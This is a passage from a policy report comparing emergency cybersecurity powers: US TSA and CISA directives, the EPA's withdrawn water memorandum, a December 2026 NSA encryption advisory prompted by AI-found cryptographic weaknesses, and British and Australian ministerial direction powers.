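- Keep unauthorised people out of critical systems.
- Monitor those systems continuously and detect attacks.
- Reduce the risk from unpatched software, on a schedule that reflects how dangerous each flaw is.

Each operator had 90 days to send TSA an implementation plan. Once TSA approved the plan, the operator had to follow it, and inspectors could check whether it did. The operator also had to write an incident response plan and set up a programme to test its defences.

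The table compares the three versions.

| Directive | Issued | What operators had to do | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline-2021-01 | May 2021 | Report incidents, name a coordinator, assess gaps | 12 hours, 7 days and 30 days |
| Pipeline-2021-02 | July 2021 | Carry out prescribed technical measures, plan for recovery, review network design | Set measure by measure |
| Pipeline-2021-02C | July 2022 | Propose ways to reach required outcomes, then test them | Plan due in 90 days |

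The required outcomes suited control systems better. An operator that could not patch an old controller could protect it by cutting it off from other networks, and TSA could count that as meeting the goal. TSA has kept the approach. In January 2025, its head of surface transportation policy, Scott Gorton, told Inside Cybersecurity that the agency was open to letting operators explain how they would protect their systems (*TSA aims for harmonization in proposed surface transportation cyber rule*, 2025).

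The disadvantage of asking for outcomes and plans is that it takes time. An operator may take three months to write a plan, TSA must then read about a hundred of them, and much of the work may come after approval. If an attacker is already active, an authority may need to prescribe a few simple measures immediately, accept alternatives where those measures do not fit, and ask for outcomes and plans afterwards. TSA followed roughly this sequence, although it apparently did not plan to.

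Outcomes are also harder to audit. An inspector can check whether a company changed its passwords by a certain date. Judging whether a network is divided well enough to keep fuel moving during an attack takes more skill, and the inspector may depend on the company's explanation of its design.

### How TSA checked the work

TSA relied mainly on operators to test themselves, requiring each one to submit an assessment plan and update it every year. Industrial Cyber's *Network segmentation, MFA among cybersecurity measures laid down in TSA Security Directive* reported that the July 2023 renewal, 02D, made the schedule stricter. Operators had to assess about a third of their security measures each year, covering all of them over three years, and report the results to TSA annually. They also had to rehearse at least two objectives of their incident response plans each year, with the staff who would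 carry them out in a real attack.

A three-year testing cycle suits a permanent programme better than an emergency. With a one-year directive, most of an operator's measures could go untested before it expired, and the cycle could finish only because the directive was renewed.

The public knows little about how well operators complied, because their reports and plans are sensitive security information. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general examined the 2021 directives and criticized TSA more than the operators. TSA had imposed the requirements in weeks, but in September 2023 the inspector general said it still needed to improve how it tracked compliance and followed up.

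### Temporary directives, renewed every year

The pipeline directives were supposed to be temporary. The first was due to expire on 28 May 2022, and TSA said repeatedly that it intended to replace the cybersecurity directives with permanent rules, but it kept renewing them, marking each renewal with a new letter. The fourth renewal of the May 2021 directive, TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D* (2024), ran until 29 May 2025. By then the outcome-based directive had reached version 02F, which took effect on 3 May 2025, according to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025).

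TSA also used the power for railroads. GAO counted five directives for pipelines, freight rail and passenger rail that TSA had issued, revised and extended. The Congressional Research Service reports more than twenty since the original pipeline directives, probably because it counts renewals separately.

TSA was already leaving emergency measures in place for long periods before the Colonial attack. GAO's *International Aviation Security* (2019) found 46 directives and emergency amendments in effect for airlines flying from foreign airports. HSToday reported that TSA's policy was to move long-lasting measures into the airlines' permanent security programmes, but that it had not done so for many of them.

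Renewal let TSA correct a requirement within a year, and later versions of the pipeline directive allowed 24 hours for incident reports instead of 12. TSA could also update its reasons. A ratification notice in the Federal Register in January 2025 cited hackers who were testing malicious software developed with AI. But operators had to invest in equipment that would last for decades, while the requirements could change or lapse every twelve months.

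In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent rule, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*. It would require pipeline and rail companies to run cyber risk management programmes and some bus companies to report incidents. The rule would cover about 293 operators, 115 of them pipeline facilities and systems, at an estimated cost of $2.14 billion over ten years. The public had until 5 February 2025 to comment.

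In June 2026, five years after the emergency that prompted the first directive, the Congressional Research Service reported that TSA had still not finalised the rule, and warned that the Trump administration's drive to cut regulation could delay or narrow it. DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026), published the following month with the government's regulatory plan, listed three actions that TSA planned for the fiscal year ending in September: on identity cards, drones and the vetting of transport workers. It did not list the pipeline and rail rule.

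### The railroads' challenge

In 2024, Canadian National, through its US subsidiaries Grand Trunk and Illinois Central, asked a federal appeals court in Chicago whether an emergency could last this long. TSA had first issued its rail directive on cybersecurity measures in October 2022 and renewed it every year since. Like the pipeline version, it required operators to write implementation plans, divide their networks, monitor them and install patches. TSA estimated that its proposed permanent rule would cost freight railroads about $100 million a year, and they were already paying much of that under the directives.

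Canadian National argued that an emergency is a definite, unforeseen event such as a fire or flood. ASLRRA and AAR (2024), two railroad associations, argued in a supporting brief that TSA had to point to "something specific" and had not done so. They also noted that other agencies had regulated cybersecurity after consulting the public. One was the Coast Guard, which proposed its rule for ships and ports in 2024 and finished it in January 2025.

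The court rejected the challenge on 21 August 2025 in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration* (FindLaw). The judges thought the railroad's definition had "intuitive appeal", but they started from the statute, which requires only that TSA determine it must act immediately. They saw nothing unusual in a long emergency, since several national emergencies had lasted more than 25 years, including one declared against Iran in 1979. TSA had also revised each directive in light of new intelligence about Russia, China and others, and the Board had repeatedly ratified them.

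The court also rejected the railroad's other arguments. The statute requires TSA to weigh costs when it issues a "regulation", but that provision does not mention security directives, so the court held that TSA did not have to weigh costs when issuing them. The court also found that Congress had made TSA responsible for security in all modes of transportation, including railroad cybersecurity. It relied only on the reasons TSA had stated in the directives, not on the classified evidence TSA had submitted.

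The judgment concerned railroads, but it also strengthens TSA's pipeline directives, which rest on the same clause. Two parts of the reasoning look weak in hindsight. The judges acknowledged that directives were probably unsuited to permanent programmes, but were reassured by signs that a permanent rule was near. Almost a year later, TSA had not issued one. The judges also had no public record that the Board had ratified the latest directive, and presumed that it had because neither side said otherwise. In an earlier case, the government had published a ratification six months late. If the Board is the main check on a power that TSA can use without public comment, courts should be able to confirm whether it has acted.

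A yearly directive may also expire before a court rules on a company's challenge to it. This happened to Canadian National, and the court responded by adding the company's petition against the nearly identical replacement directive to the same case.

### The water-system memorandum

The EPA faced a similar danger in water systems, where hackers could interfere with pumps or chemical dosing, but it had no equivalent of section 114(l)(2). On 3 March 2023 it sent the states a memorandum reinterpreting an existing inspection rule.

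States inspect public water systems through sanitary surveys, which cover a system's water source, equipment, operation and maintenance, among other things. The EPA argued that equipment and operation already included operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. On this reading, states had to evaluate the technology's cybersecurity during the surveys or through an equivalent programme, and utilities would have to fix serious weaknesses. According to JD Supra, the EPA cited the Safe Drinking Water Act as its legal basis.

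An agency can issue an interpretive rule without public comment if the rule only explains what existing law requires. Such a rule does not have the force of law and cannot create a new duty. The EPA therefore had to show that the law had always required states to look at cybersecurity, although the surveys had not normally covered it.

Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the EPA's memorandum in the federal appeals court in St. Louis on 17 April 2023, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams. Two associations of water utilities joined the challenge. One, the American Water Works Association (AWWA), objected that the EPA had bypassed public comment and the process that Congress had set up for water-system cybersecurity. In 2018 Congress had required larger utilities to assess their own risks, including cyber risks, and to certify to the EPA that they had done so.

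AWWA also objected on practical grounds, arguing that state inspectors lacked the expertise to judge cybersecurity and that the public notification requirements for sanitary surveys could expose a utility's weaknesses to attackers.

The court suspended the memorandum on 12 July. The head of the EPA's water office withdrew it on 11 October, and Fox (2023) gave the litigation as the reason in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*. The Record's *EPA says litigation from Republicans and water companies forced withdrawal* attributed the decision to lawsuits by the three states and both associations.

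Six weeks later, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. They targeted devices that were reachable from the internet and often still used the manufacturer's default password. A cybersecurity check might have found that kind of weakness, but the memorandum would probably not have led to one at Aliquippa in time, because states survey most community water systems only once every three years.

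### Why the directives survived

The two disputes are not perfectly comparable, because the court in St. Louis never ruled on whether the EPA's memorandum was lawful and a different court heard the railroads' case. Still, the most important difference is fairly clear. Congress had explicitly told TSA that it could skip public comment in an emergency, while the EPA had to find its authority in an inspection rule that predated the problem and argue that the result was nothing new.

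The EPA had an emergency power of its own under the Safe Drinking Water Act, which lets it issue orders when state and local authorities have not acted and contamination or a potential attack may present an imminent and substantial danger to health. The EPA could use that power against a particular threat, but would have struggled to use it to justify a nationwide inspection programme.

Scale and enforcement also mattered. TSA dealt directly with about a hundred pipeline operators and could fine those that disobeyed. The EPA's memorandum covered roughly 150,000 public water systems and depended on the states to inspect them. Some states objected to the work and had the lawyers and legal standing to challenge it in court. TSA could also promise to keep operators' reports confidential, and lack of confidentiality was one of the water utilities' main complaints.

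Section 114(l)(2) covers only transportation security, so TSA could not use it to order an AI developer to protect its model weights. An agency that tried to regulate AI developers by reinterpreting an older law would be in much the same position as the EPA. Congress could give an agency a clause like TSA's, preferably adding a limit on the number of renewals and a requirement to publish each ratification promptly, both of which TSA's clause lacks.

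## Cyber directives to US agencies and the December 2026 encryption warning

In an emergency, CISA, which receives the pipeline operators' incident reports, can order civilian federal agencies, but not private companies, to secure their computers. It has set deadlines as short as noon the next day. In December 2026, after AI companies found weaknesses in encryption that much of the internet uses, the government relied mainly on advice. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, urged a faster switch to new encryption without revealing what the companies had found.

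### Emergency directives

Congress created CISA's emergency power in December 2015, in section 3553(h) of title 44 of the United States Code. When a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or incident poses a substantial threat to an agency's information security, the Secretary of Homeland Security, in practice through CISA, can direct the head of the agency to take "any lawful action" in operating the agency's systems. The public is not consulted, because the government is instructing its own agencies.

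The directive must state its reasons and duration, use the least intrusive means available, and last for the shortest practicable period. It cannot cover Defense Department or intelligence agency systems. It also cannot cover national security systems, which are networks that hold classified information or are critical to military and intelligence work.

For less urgent problems, CISA issues binding operational directives, which set standing duties for the same civilian agencies. A November 2021 directive requires them to fix every flaw in CISA's public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, normally within two weeks for new flaws. CISA can therefore set a new deadline by adding a flaw to the catalogue.

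The emergency power covers systems that contractors run for an agency, so it could affect an AI developer that hosts a model for a civilian department. But the department is the one that must comply, and it would have to act through its contract with the developer. CISA could not use the power to make the developer protect the model weights on its own training computers.

### Three emergencies

On 13 December 2020 the security company FireEye reported that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network monitoring program made by SolarWinds. CISA issued a directive that night, a Sunday, ordering agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected versions immediately, look for listed traces of the attack, and report completion by noon on Monday. Agencies with the skills to do so also had to copy the machines' memory first, because switching a machine off would destroy evidence.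 The short deadline was realistic because networks can run without Orion, which only monitors them.

By the time of the directive, the hackers had broken into nine federal agencies. SolarWinds had been distributing the infected updates since March, and the United States later identified the hackers as Russian foreign intelligence. In January 2021 CISA ordered agencies that had run the affected versions to carry out forensic analysis, and told departments' chief information officers to report later that month.

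The Ivanti directive of 19 January 2024 concerned devices that let staff connect to an office network from home. Attackers were exploiting two flaws in the devices, and Ivanti had no patch yet, so CISA gave agencies three days to install the company's workaround as a compensatory measure and run a tool that looked for signs of a break-in. Agencies also had to install the patches within 48 hours of release.

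Attackers soon bypassed the workaround. On 31 January CISA told agencies to disconnect every affected device by the end of 2 February. They could reconnect a device only after resetting it to factory settings, rebuilding it and replacing its keys and passwords. Hackers also had access to CISA's own chemical security database through an Ivanti device from 23 to 26 January, starting the day after the deadline for the workaround.

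In September 2025, attackers were altering Cisco firewalls in ways that survived a restart. CISA gave agencies until the end of the next day to send it memory copies from their internet-facing devices, and five days to remove equipment that Cisco was about to stop supporting. The copies let CISA look for intruders itself instead of relying on each agency's judgement.

The table lists the deadlines set by these directives and by an October 2025 directive on products from F5, whose equipment manages network traffic.

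| Directive | Issued | First deadline | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 21-01 | 13 December 2020 | Disconnect immediately | Noon on 14 December |
| Ivanti, 24-01 | 19 January 2024 | Install the workaround by 22 January | 26 January |
| Cisco, 25-03 | 25 September 2025 | Submit memory copies by 26 September | 2 October |
| F5, 26-01 | 15 October 2025 | Update the main products by 22 October | 29 October |

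### Checking and closing the directives

Agencies report using a template that CISA supplies, and the Cisco case shows why the template should require details. In November 2025, CISA found devices that agencies had marked as patched but that were running software versions still vulnerable to the attack. A template with only a yes-or-no box would have hidden the mistake.

The best public figures on compliance come from a 2015 directive in which the Department of Homeland Security gave agencies 30 days to fix critical vulnerabilities that its scans found on their internet-facing systems. GAO reported in 2020 that over four years agencies had fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 such vulnerabilities on time, or roughly 70%. The department could measure this because it did the scanning. For other directives it relied more on agencies' own reports, and GAO criticized it for having no strategy to check them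 independently.

CISA cannot fine an agency that misses a deadline. It can report the agency to the White House budget office and Congress, which control the agency's money, but this is a weaker threat than a regulator has over a company.

On 8 January 2026 CISA closed ten emergency directives, the most it had ever retired at once. It said agencies had finished the work or the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities now covered it. One of them, the SolarWinds directive, was more than five years old, which is a long time for an instrument that the law limits to the shortest practicable period. However, leaving a finished directive open places little burden on agencies.

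### The lattice papers and the NSA's warning

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and some problems, such as finding the point closest to a given position, are extremely hard to solve. Two standards rely on this difficulty. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both are forms of post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

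Unreleased Claude models had found a faster quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind both standards. Mediafax's *AI-ul Anthropic a descoperit o metodă de atac asupra criptării viitorului* reproduces Anthropic's statement that the method is faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses. At real key sizes, it is far slower than existing attacks. The result lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose repeating patterns both standards use, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Anthropic still recommended moving to post-quantum cryptography.

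On Wednesday 2 December the NSA issued a press release and a technical advisory about "recent discoveries", reported to the government by AI companies, that affected some encryption in current use. The agency called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. It urged operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

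The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a calmer joint statement. In consultation with the companies, they had concluded that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption. A few hours later, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle said they strongly supported the government's guidance. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, confirmed that his company had been briefed, but he could not give all the details. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) adds that, according to Prince, the researchers had given the industry time to act before any techniques became public.

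The two events were easy to confuse, and Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* presented the joint statement as a response to reports about lattices. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, in a story carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also said that the warning related to other algorithms and that the post-quantum standards remained safe. The NSA was urging everyone to adopt lattice-based standards, which would have made little sense if someone had broken them.

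### What the companies probably found

No official statement names the weakened algorithm, but the evidence points to elliptic curve cryptography, which protects most web connections and many messaging apps. Each computer multiplies a fixed point on a curve by a secret number and sends the result. An eavesdropper has to recover the secret number from the result, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. On a 256-bit curve, the best publicly known method for an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps, which no computer could finish. The larger P-384 curve raises that to about 2^192. RSA, the main older alternative, relies instead on the difficulty of factoring a large number into its two primes.

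In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) worked out a likely answer within hours from the list of algorithms the NSA told operators to hunt for in their systems. The list covers every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, including the two most widely used, P-256 and Curve25519, but it does not include RSA. He concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum method would not be a significant threat without better quantum computers, which the NSA did not mention.

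The list alone is weak evidence because it names algorithms that the NSA's approved suites leave out. HS Today's *NSA Releases Future Quantum-Resistant (QR) Algorithm Requirements for National Security Systems* dates the older suite to 2016, so P-256 was off the approved list long before AI models could do this kind of mathematics. Valsorda's stronger evidence is the advisory's fallback options. Where operators cannot yet use post-quantum signatures, the NSA accepts P-384 or 3072-bit RSA, and even 2048-bit RSA for some old equipment. By the usual estimates, 2048-bit RSA is easier to break than P-256, so accepting it but not P-256 would be odd unless something had changed.

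NBC News reached a similar conclusion from an unnamed source. According to Head Topics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography*, the source told NBC that OpenAI and Anthropic had found the flaws, and that the research sharply shortened the time attackers would need to break P-256 and Curve25519 but did not affect RSA. But Prince told administrators to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. He may simply have been cautious, since a large quantum computer would break both.

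### Who had to act

A 1990 presidential directive makes the director of the NSA the National Manager for national security systems. National Security Memorandum 8, which President Biden signed in January 2022, lets the National Manager issue emergency and binding operational directives to agencies that own or operate those systems, much as CISA does for civilian agencies. A separate government policy specifies which encryption algorithms the systems may use.

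The December document was an advisory, however, and the press release used the verb "advises". Operators of national security systems already had to move to the NSA's newer suite of algorithms, and the advisory urged them to do it sooner. The NSA may also have sent them a directive, which it would not have to publish.

The NSA asked operators to list the algorithms each system uses, replace the weak ones, and isolate and monitor systems that "cannot be remediated immediately", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Isolation reduces the risk without fixing the weakness, and some equipment may need it for years. The NSA warned that the algorithms that check a device's built-in software can be difficult to update, so an agency that buys the wrong hardware may have to replace it (The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice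 research* (2026)).

An executive order of 22 June 2026 gave each civilian agency 30 days to appoint someone to lead the migration to post-quantum cryptography, and gave the White House budget office (OMB) 90 days to issue guidance (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026). OMB's guidance, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), excludes national security systems. The longer deadlines are 2030 for some uses on the most important systems and 2031 for others, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). The joint statement of December promised, without a deadline, to accelerate the migration through closer coordination with industry.

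The advice did not legally bind private companies, including the eight that endorsed it. Their statement set no dates for their own migration. Some companies acted within days. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* announced changes to the Firefox browser, although nobody had told Mozilla what the discoveries were. Firefox would still prefer a hybrid method that combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, so that an attacker has to break both. If a website did not support this method, Firefox would now prefer P-384 to the 256-bit curves.

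Mozilla could act quickly because Firefox had supported the hybrid method since October 2024 and already used post-quantum encryption for 52% of the secure connections it started. Most of the rest depended on website operators. Digital certificates, which prove that a website is genuine, were further behind. No publicly trusted authority yet issued post-quantum ones, so websites could not have obtained them within a week even under a binding order.

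### Urgent advice with secret reasons

The government had a good reason for secrecy. When CISA issued its SolarWinds directive, the attackers already knew how the attack worked, so CISA could publish the technical details without helping them much. In December 2026, as far as is publicly known, attackers did not have the new method, and an explanation could have given it to them before defenders were ready.

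But secrecy made the advice harder to follow. An organisation that relied on Prince might have thought RSA useless even as a stopgap, while one that relied on NBC's source might have switched to it. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor quoted by The Block, thought the NSA might be reacting to a new attack on RSA or elliptic curves, or to the lattice papers after all. Organisations would need different fixes depending on which explanation was right.

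The two official statements also didn't make clear how urgent the problem was. Mozilla's engineers assumed that well-resourced states might now be able to break at least one common system, and described this as an "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets. That would be consistent with both statements, because a threat can be immediate without being widespread. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, was less alarmed and called the warning a strategic call to arms, not a tactical emergency. A frontier AI developer should probably have treated the warning as more urgent than a bank did, since foreign intelligence services have more reason to use a scarce and expensive attack on the developer.

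The secrecy may also have protected less than intended. Valsorda publicly identified the probable target on the day of the advisory, and an intelligence service could have made the same inference. The method remained secret, which matters more, but knowing that an attack exists gives other researchers a reason to look for one.

An authority can explain itself in several ways without publishing everything. CISA sent agencies an emergency directive about stolen Microsoft emails on 2 April 2024 but did not publish it until nine days later. The NRC and TSA gave secret details to people with security clearances at the companies they regulated. Neither approach would have reached the millions of organisations that use elliptic curves, but outside experts could have vouched for the warning. Anthropic had shared its lattice results before publication with independent cryptographers, who then stated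 publicly that the results posed no practical threat. A similar panel could examine an undisclosed finding and confirm its seriousness without describing the method. That would have been useful here because the government's assessment drew on advice from the companies that made the discoveries, and outsiders could not check it.

Section 3553(h) requires CISA to give its reasons only to the agencies. A private company, however, could challenge an order in court, and the court in the railroad case relied on TSA's stated reasons, not its classified evidence. A law that let an agency issue binding orders to AI developers based on an undisclosed discovery would therefore need, in addition to a panel, a procedure for judges to examine the evidence in private, and perhaps for lawyers with security clearances to contest it.

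### Discoveries that attackers would want

The companies that found the weaknesses also had to protect their findings from theft. Sabin and Olson (2026), in *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning*, note that any such algorithm becomes a prime target for foreign spies, even if the company that found it discloses it responsibly. An attacker who steals it does not need the model weights, the computers to run them or the skill to repeat the research.

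News of Anthropic's lattice research leaked before publication. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*, another Wall Street Journal report, reports that the company had presented the findings at an invitation-only meeting of cryptographers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November. Word began to spread over the Thanksgiving weekend and caused fears that someone had broken the encryption banks use. The leak did no lasting harm because the attack was impractical, but a similar leak about a practical attack could have put people at risk.

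Sharing unpublished findings makes them harder to keep secret, because each recipient adds staff, computers and messages that a spy could target. Government officials had to assess the findings, and companies such as Cloudflare needed at least some information to prepare a defence. A developer can limit this risk by telling most recipients only which algorithm to replace and by when, and sharing the method only with the few people who must check it.

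The F5 directive shows what can happen when such information gets out. Hackers working for a foreign state had spent a long time in F5's networks and stolen source code and details of flaws that the company had not yet fixed. F5 discovered the breach in August 2025, but the Justice Department allowed it to delay public disclosure, and CISA's seven-day deadline did not start running until 15 October. F5 was able to release patches that day. By contrast, if someone steals a method for breaking elliptic curves, migrating to new encryption will take years and cannot protect messages that adversaries have already recorded.

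The NSA addressed its advisory to the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, who had to replace the encryption. CISA's emergency power does not cover an AI company's own research computers, and the NSA's covers them only if they are part of a national security system. So neither agency could use those powers to make a developer store a discovery securely, restrict who could read it, or report its theft within hours.

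## Ministerial directions in Britain and Australia

In Britain and Australia a minister can order certain private companies to protect their systems on national security grounds, which CISA and the NSA cannot do. The British government used such a power in October 2022 to make telecoms operators remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. By December 2026 a bill extending a similar power to energy, water, health and other sectors was close to passing. Australia's government can go further and have its own technicians work on a company's systems if the company cannot or will not deal with a serious cyberattack.

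### Britain's order to remove Huawei equipment

Under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, the Secretary of State (the cabinet minister responsible) can designate a supplier if he or she concludes that this is necessary for national security. The minister can then direct telecoms operators to limit or stop their use of that supplier's products. A direction must also be necessary for national security and proportionate to its aim.

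The minister must consult the supplier and the operators as far as reasonably practicable, unless doing so would harm national security. The government sent drafts to Huawei and the operators in February 2022. In October it designated Huawei and directed 35 operators to meet the following deadlines.

| What operators had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Stop installing new Huawei equipment in 5G networks | Immediately |
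| Remove Huawei equipment from sites significant to national security | 28 January 2023 |
| Limit Huawei to 35% of the full-fibre network that reaches customers | 31 October 2023 |
| Remove Huawei equipment from the network core, which routes calls and data | 31 December 2023 |
| Remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks entirely | End of 2027 |

The government had first proposed a January 2023 deadline for the core. It gave operators eleven more months because the pandemic and supply shortages had delayed their work, and rushing the work could have caused outages.

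The government had announced in July 2020 that Huawei would have to leave 5G networks by the end of 2027, so operators had been working towards that date for two years before the direction made it binding. Like the nuclear regulator's order of February 2002, the direction mostly turned work already under way into a legal duty. The Act would allow a deadline of days, but the Huawei case is no evidence that operators could meet one.

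Ofcom, the communications regulator, gathers evidence on compliance when the Secretary of State tells it to, but the Secretary of State decides whether an operator has broken a direction. The maximum penalty is 10% of turnover, or £100,000 a day while a breach continues. BT, one of the largest operators, missed the deadline to remove Huawei equipment from its core network because some older 2G and 3G services still depended on it, but no fine was made public.

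The government published the Huawei direction, but could have kept it secret under the Act. On national security grounds, the minister can withhold the reasons, keep the text from Parliament, and forbid a company from revealing that the direction exists.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill in November 2025, and the two Houses of Parliament were still settling the final text a year later. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. The power to issue directions therefore did not yet exist at the start of December 2026. After the bill becomes law, ministers will still have to make further regulations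 before they can use the power.

The UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities*, a policy paper last updated in March 2026, explains why ministers want this power. In 2024 the United States reported that Chinese state hackers had gained access to American water, energy and transport networks, possibly to prepare for later attacks. If the same happened in Britain, the government would have no legal power to make the affected companies act.

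Under the bill, the Secretary of State can issue a direction only if they consider that a compromise of a company's network or information systems, or the threat of one, creates a risk to national security. Ministers can therefore act before an attack, and they do not have to identify the attacker. The direction must be necessary and proportionate, and it must specify what the company has to do or stop doing, and by when.

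A direction could, for instance, order a company to search its network for signs of an intruder or to remove one. The bill gives a non-exhaustive list of the kinds of measure a direction may contain. Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister who took the bill through its Commons committee, argued that a closed list might leave out the response to a new threat, according to the debate transcript, TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026).

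If a direction conflicts with another legal duty, the direction prevails. Narayan gave the example of a company told not to report a vulnerability to its regulator while fixing it. The rule spares the company from choosing which law to break, but the regulator may not know about a serious weakness in a company it supervises. US nuclear operators, by contrast, had to report such conflicts to their regulator.

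The maximum penalty for disobeying a direction is £17 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher, with up to £100,000 a day for a continuing breach. The maximum for withholding information or breaking a secrecy condition is £10 million or £50,000 a day. The minister must first notify the company of the suspected breach and consider its reply. The company can ask a court to review the decision.

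The government intends to presume that only the turnover of the company that received the direction counts, not that of its whole group. This could matter for a large foreign AI developer with a small British subsidiary, since 10% of the subsidiary's turnover might be less than £17 million. The daily penalty would add at most £36.5 million over a year, which a developer with revenue in the tens of billions could afford. The government would have to show that the group's turnover should count, or rely more on the company's wish to stay on good terms with it.

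### Whether the bill would reach an AI developer

The bill does not regulate the training of AI models. It updates 2018 rules, which cover essential services such as energy, water, transport and health, as well as online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. It extends them to data centres, medium and large managed service providers, and suppliers that a regulator designates as critical.

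The bill is most likely to reach a frontier developer through its data centres. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, a legal briefing, gives the threshold as 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if the company uses the centre only for its own needs. A site built to train frontier models would far exceed both, so a developer that ran its own large data centre in Britain would come under the bill as a data centre operator.

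If the developer rented space instead, the duties would fall on its landlord. The government could direct the landlord to restrict entry to the building, look for intruders or cut a network connection. But the landlord usually doesn't control the developer's accounts and software, so a direction wouldn't limit which employees may copy the model weights or what an AI agent may do during a test.

Managed service providers look after other organisations' IT, for example through remote support or security monitoring. A developer that only sells access to a model does not obviously fit that description, though one whose AI agents maintain a customer's computers would come closer. It is also unclear whether a model offered over the internet counts as cloud computing. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, two members of the Lords, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of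 a digital service to find out whether the definition already covered generative AI.

The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) contains that proposal and government amendments that would extend the power to issue directions. Ministers could make regulations naming further companies, or types of company, that carry on essential activities or provide "essential goods or services". Both Houses would normally have to approve the regulations first, with a faster procedure for urgent cases. If this became law, ministers might be able to name AI developers whose models hospitals or power companies depend on. The power would be harder to use on a research cluster that serves no essential customer.

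A separate government amendment, which follows the Huawei model, would let ministers tell an operator of essential services to stop using a supplier's products if those products posed a risk to national security. An AI developer could lose customers as a result, and the government would normally have to consult the developer first. But the direction would bind the customers, so it could not make the developer protect its weights. Lord Holmes, quoted in Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, objected that a related scheme could force companies to submit technology contracts for security clearance before signing them.

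Some peers wanted powers over AI companies themselves. Lord Clement-Jones and others proposed letting ministers order the shutdown of data centres or widely used AI systems in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Companies would have had to install the equipment needed to obey such an order and rehearse using it, and the minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days. The government resisted, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". Lord Clement-Jones also proposed that AISI should be able to set standards for frontier systems, inspect them and suspend those that fell short.

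The government preferred to collect information. It tabled an amendment on AI-related incidents on 19 October 2026, with detailed rules to follow after consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The new clause covers incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Jack Miller, whose company monitors AI agents and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules, complained that this would exclude agents that nobody had been overseeing. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that when a minister was asked in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, he replied that he might have to provide one in writing.

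### Australia's three powers

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers eleven sectors, including energy, health care, communications, and data storage or processing. In December 2021 Parliament added emergency powers that the government calls "government assistance". Before officials can use any of them, the Minister for Home Affairs must be satisfied that:

- A serious incident has happened, is happening or is imminent, and has affected or is likely to affect critical infrastructure.
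- There is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security.
- No existing regulatory system would provide a practical and effective response.

The conditions become stricter as the powers become more intrusive.

| Power | What officials can do | Further conditions | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information direction | Demand information about the incident | The information is likely to help the response | Civil penalty |
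| Action direction | Order the company to do, or stop doing, something specific | The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps; the order is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible | A fine, up to two years in prison, or both |
| Intervention | Examine or change the company's computers, install software, disconnect equipment | The conditions for an action direction apply; such a direction would not work; the Prime Minister and Defence Minister agree | Technicians can enter the premises, with police help |

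The technicians come from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. They cannot use the power to attack the hackers. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, a much shorter limit than for US pipeline directives. The minister can issue a new one only if the conditions are still met. In 2024 Parliament extended the information and action powers to incidents other than cyberattacks, but kept interventions limited to cyberattacks.

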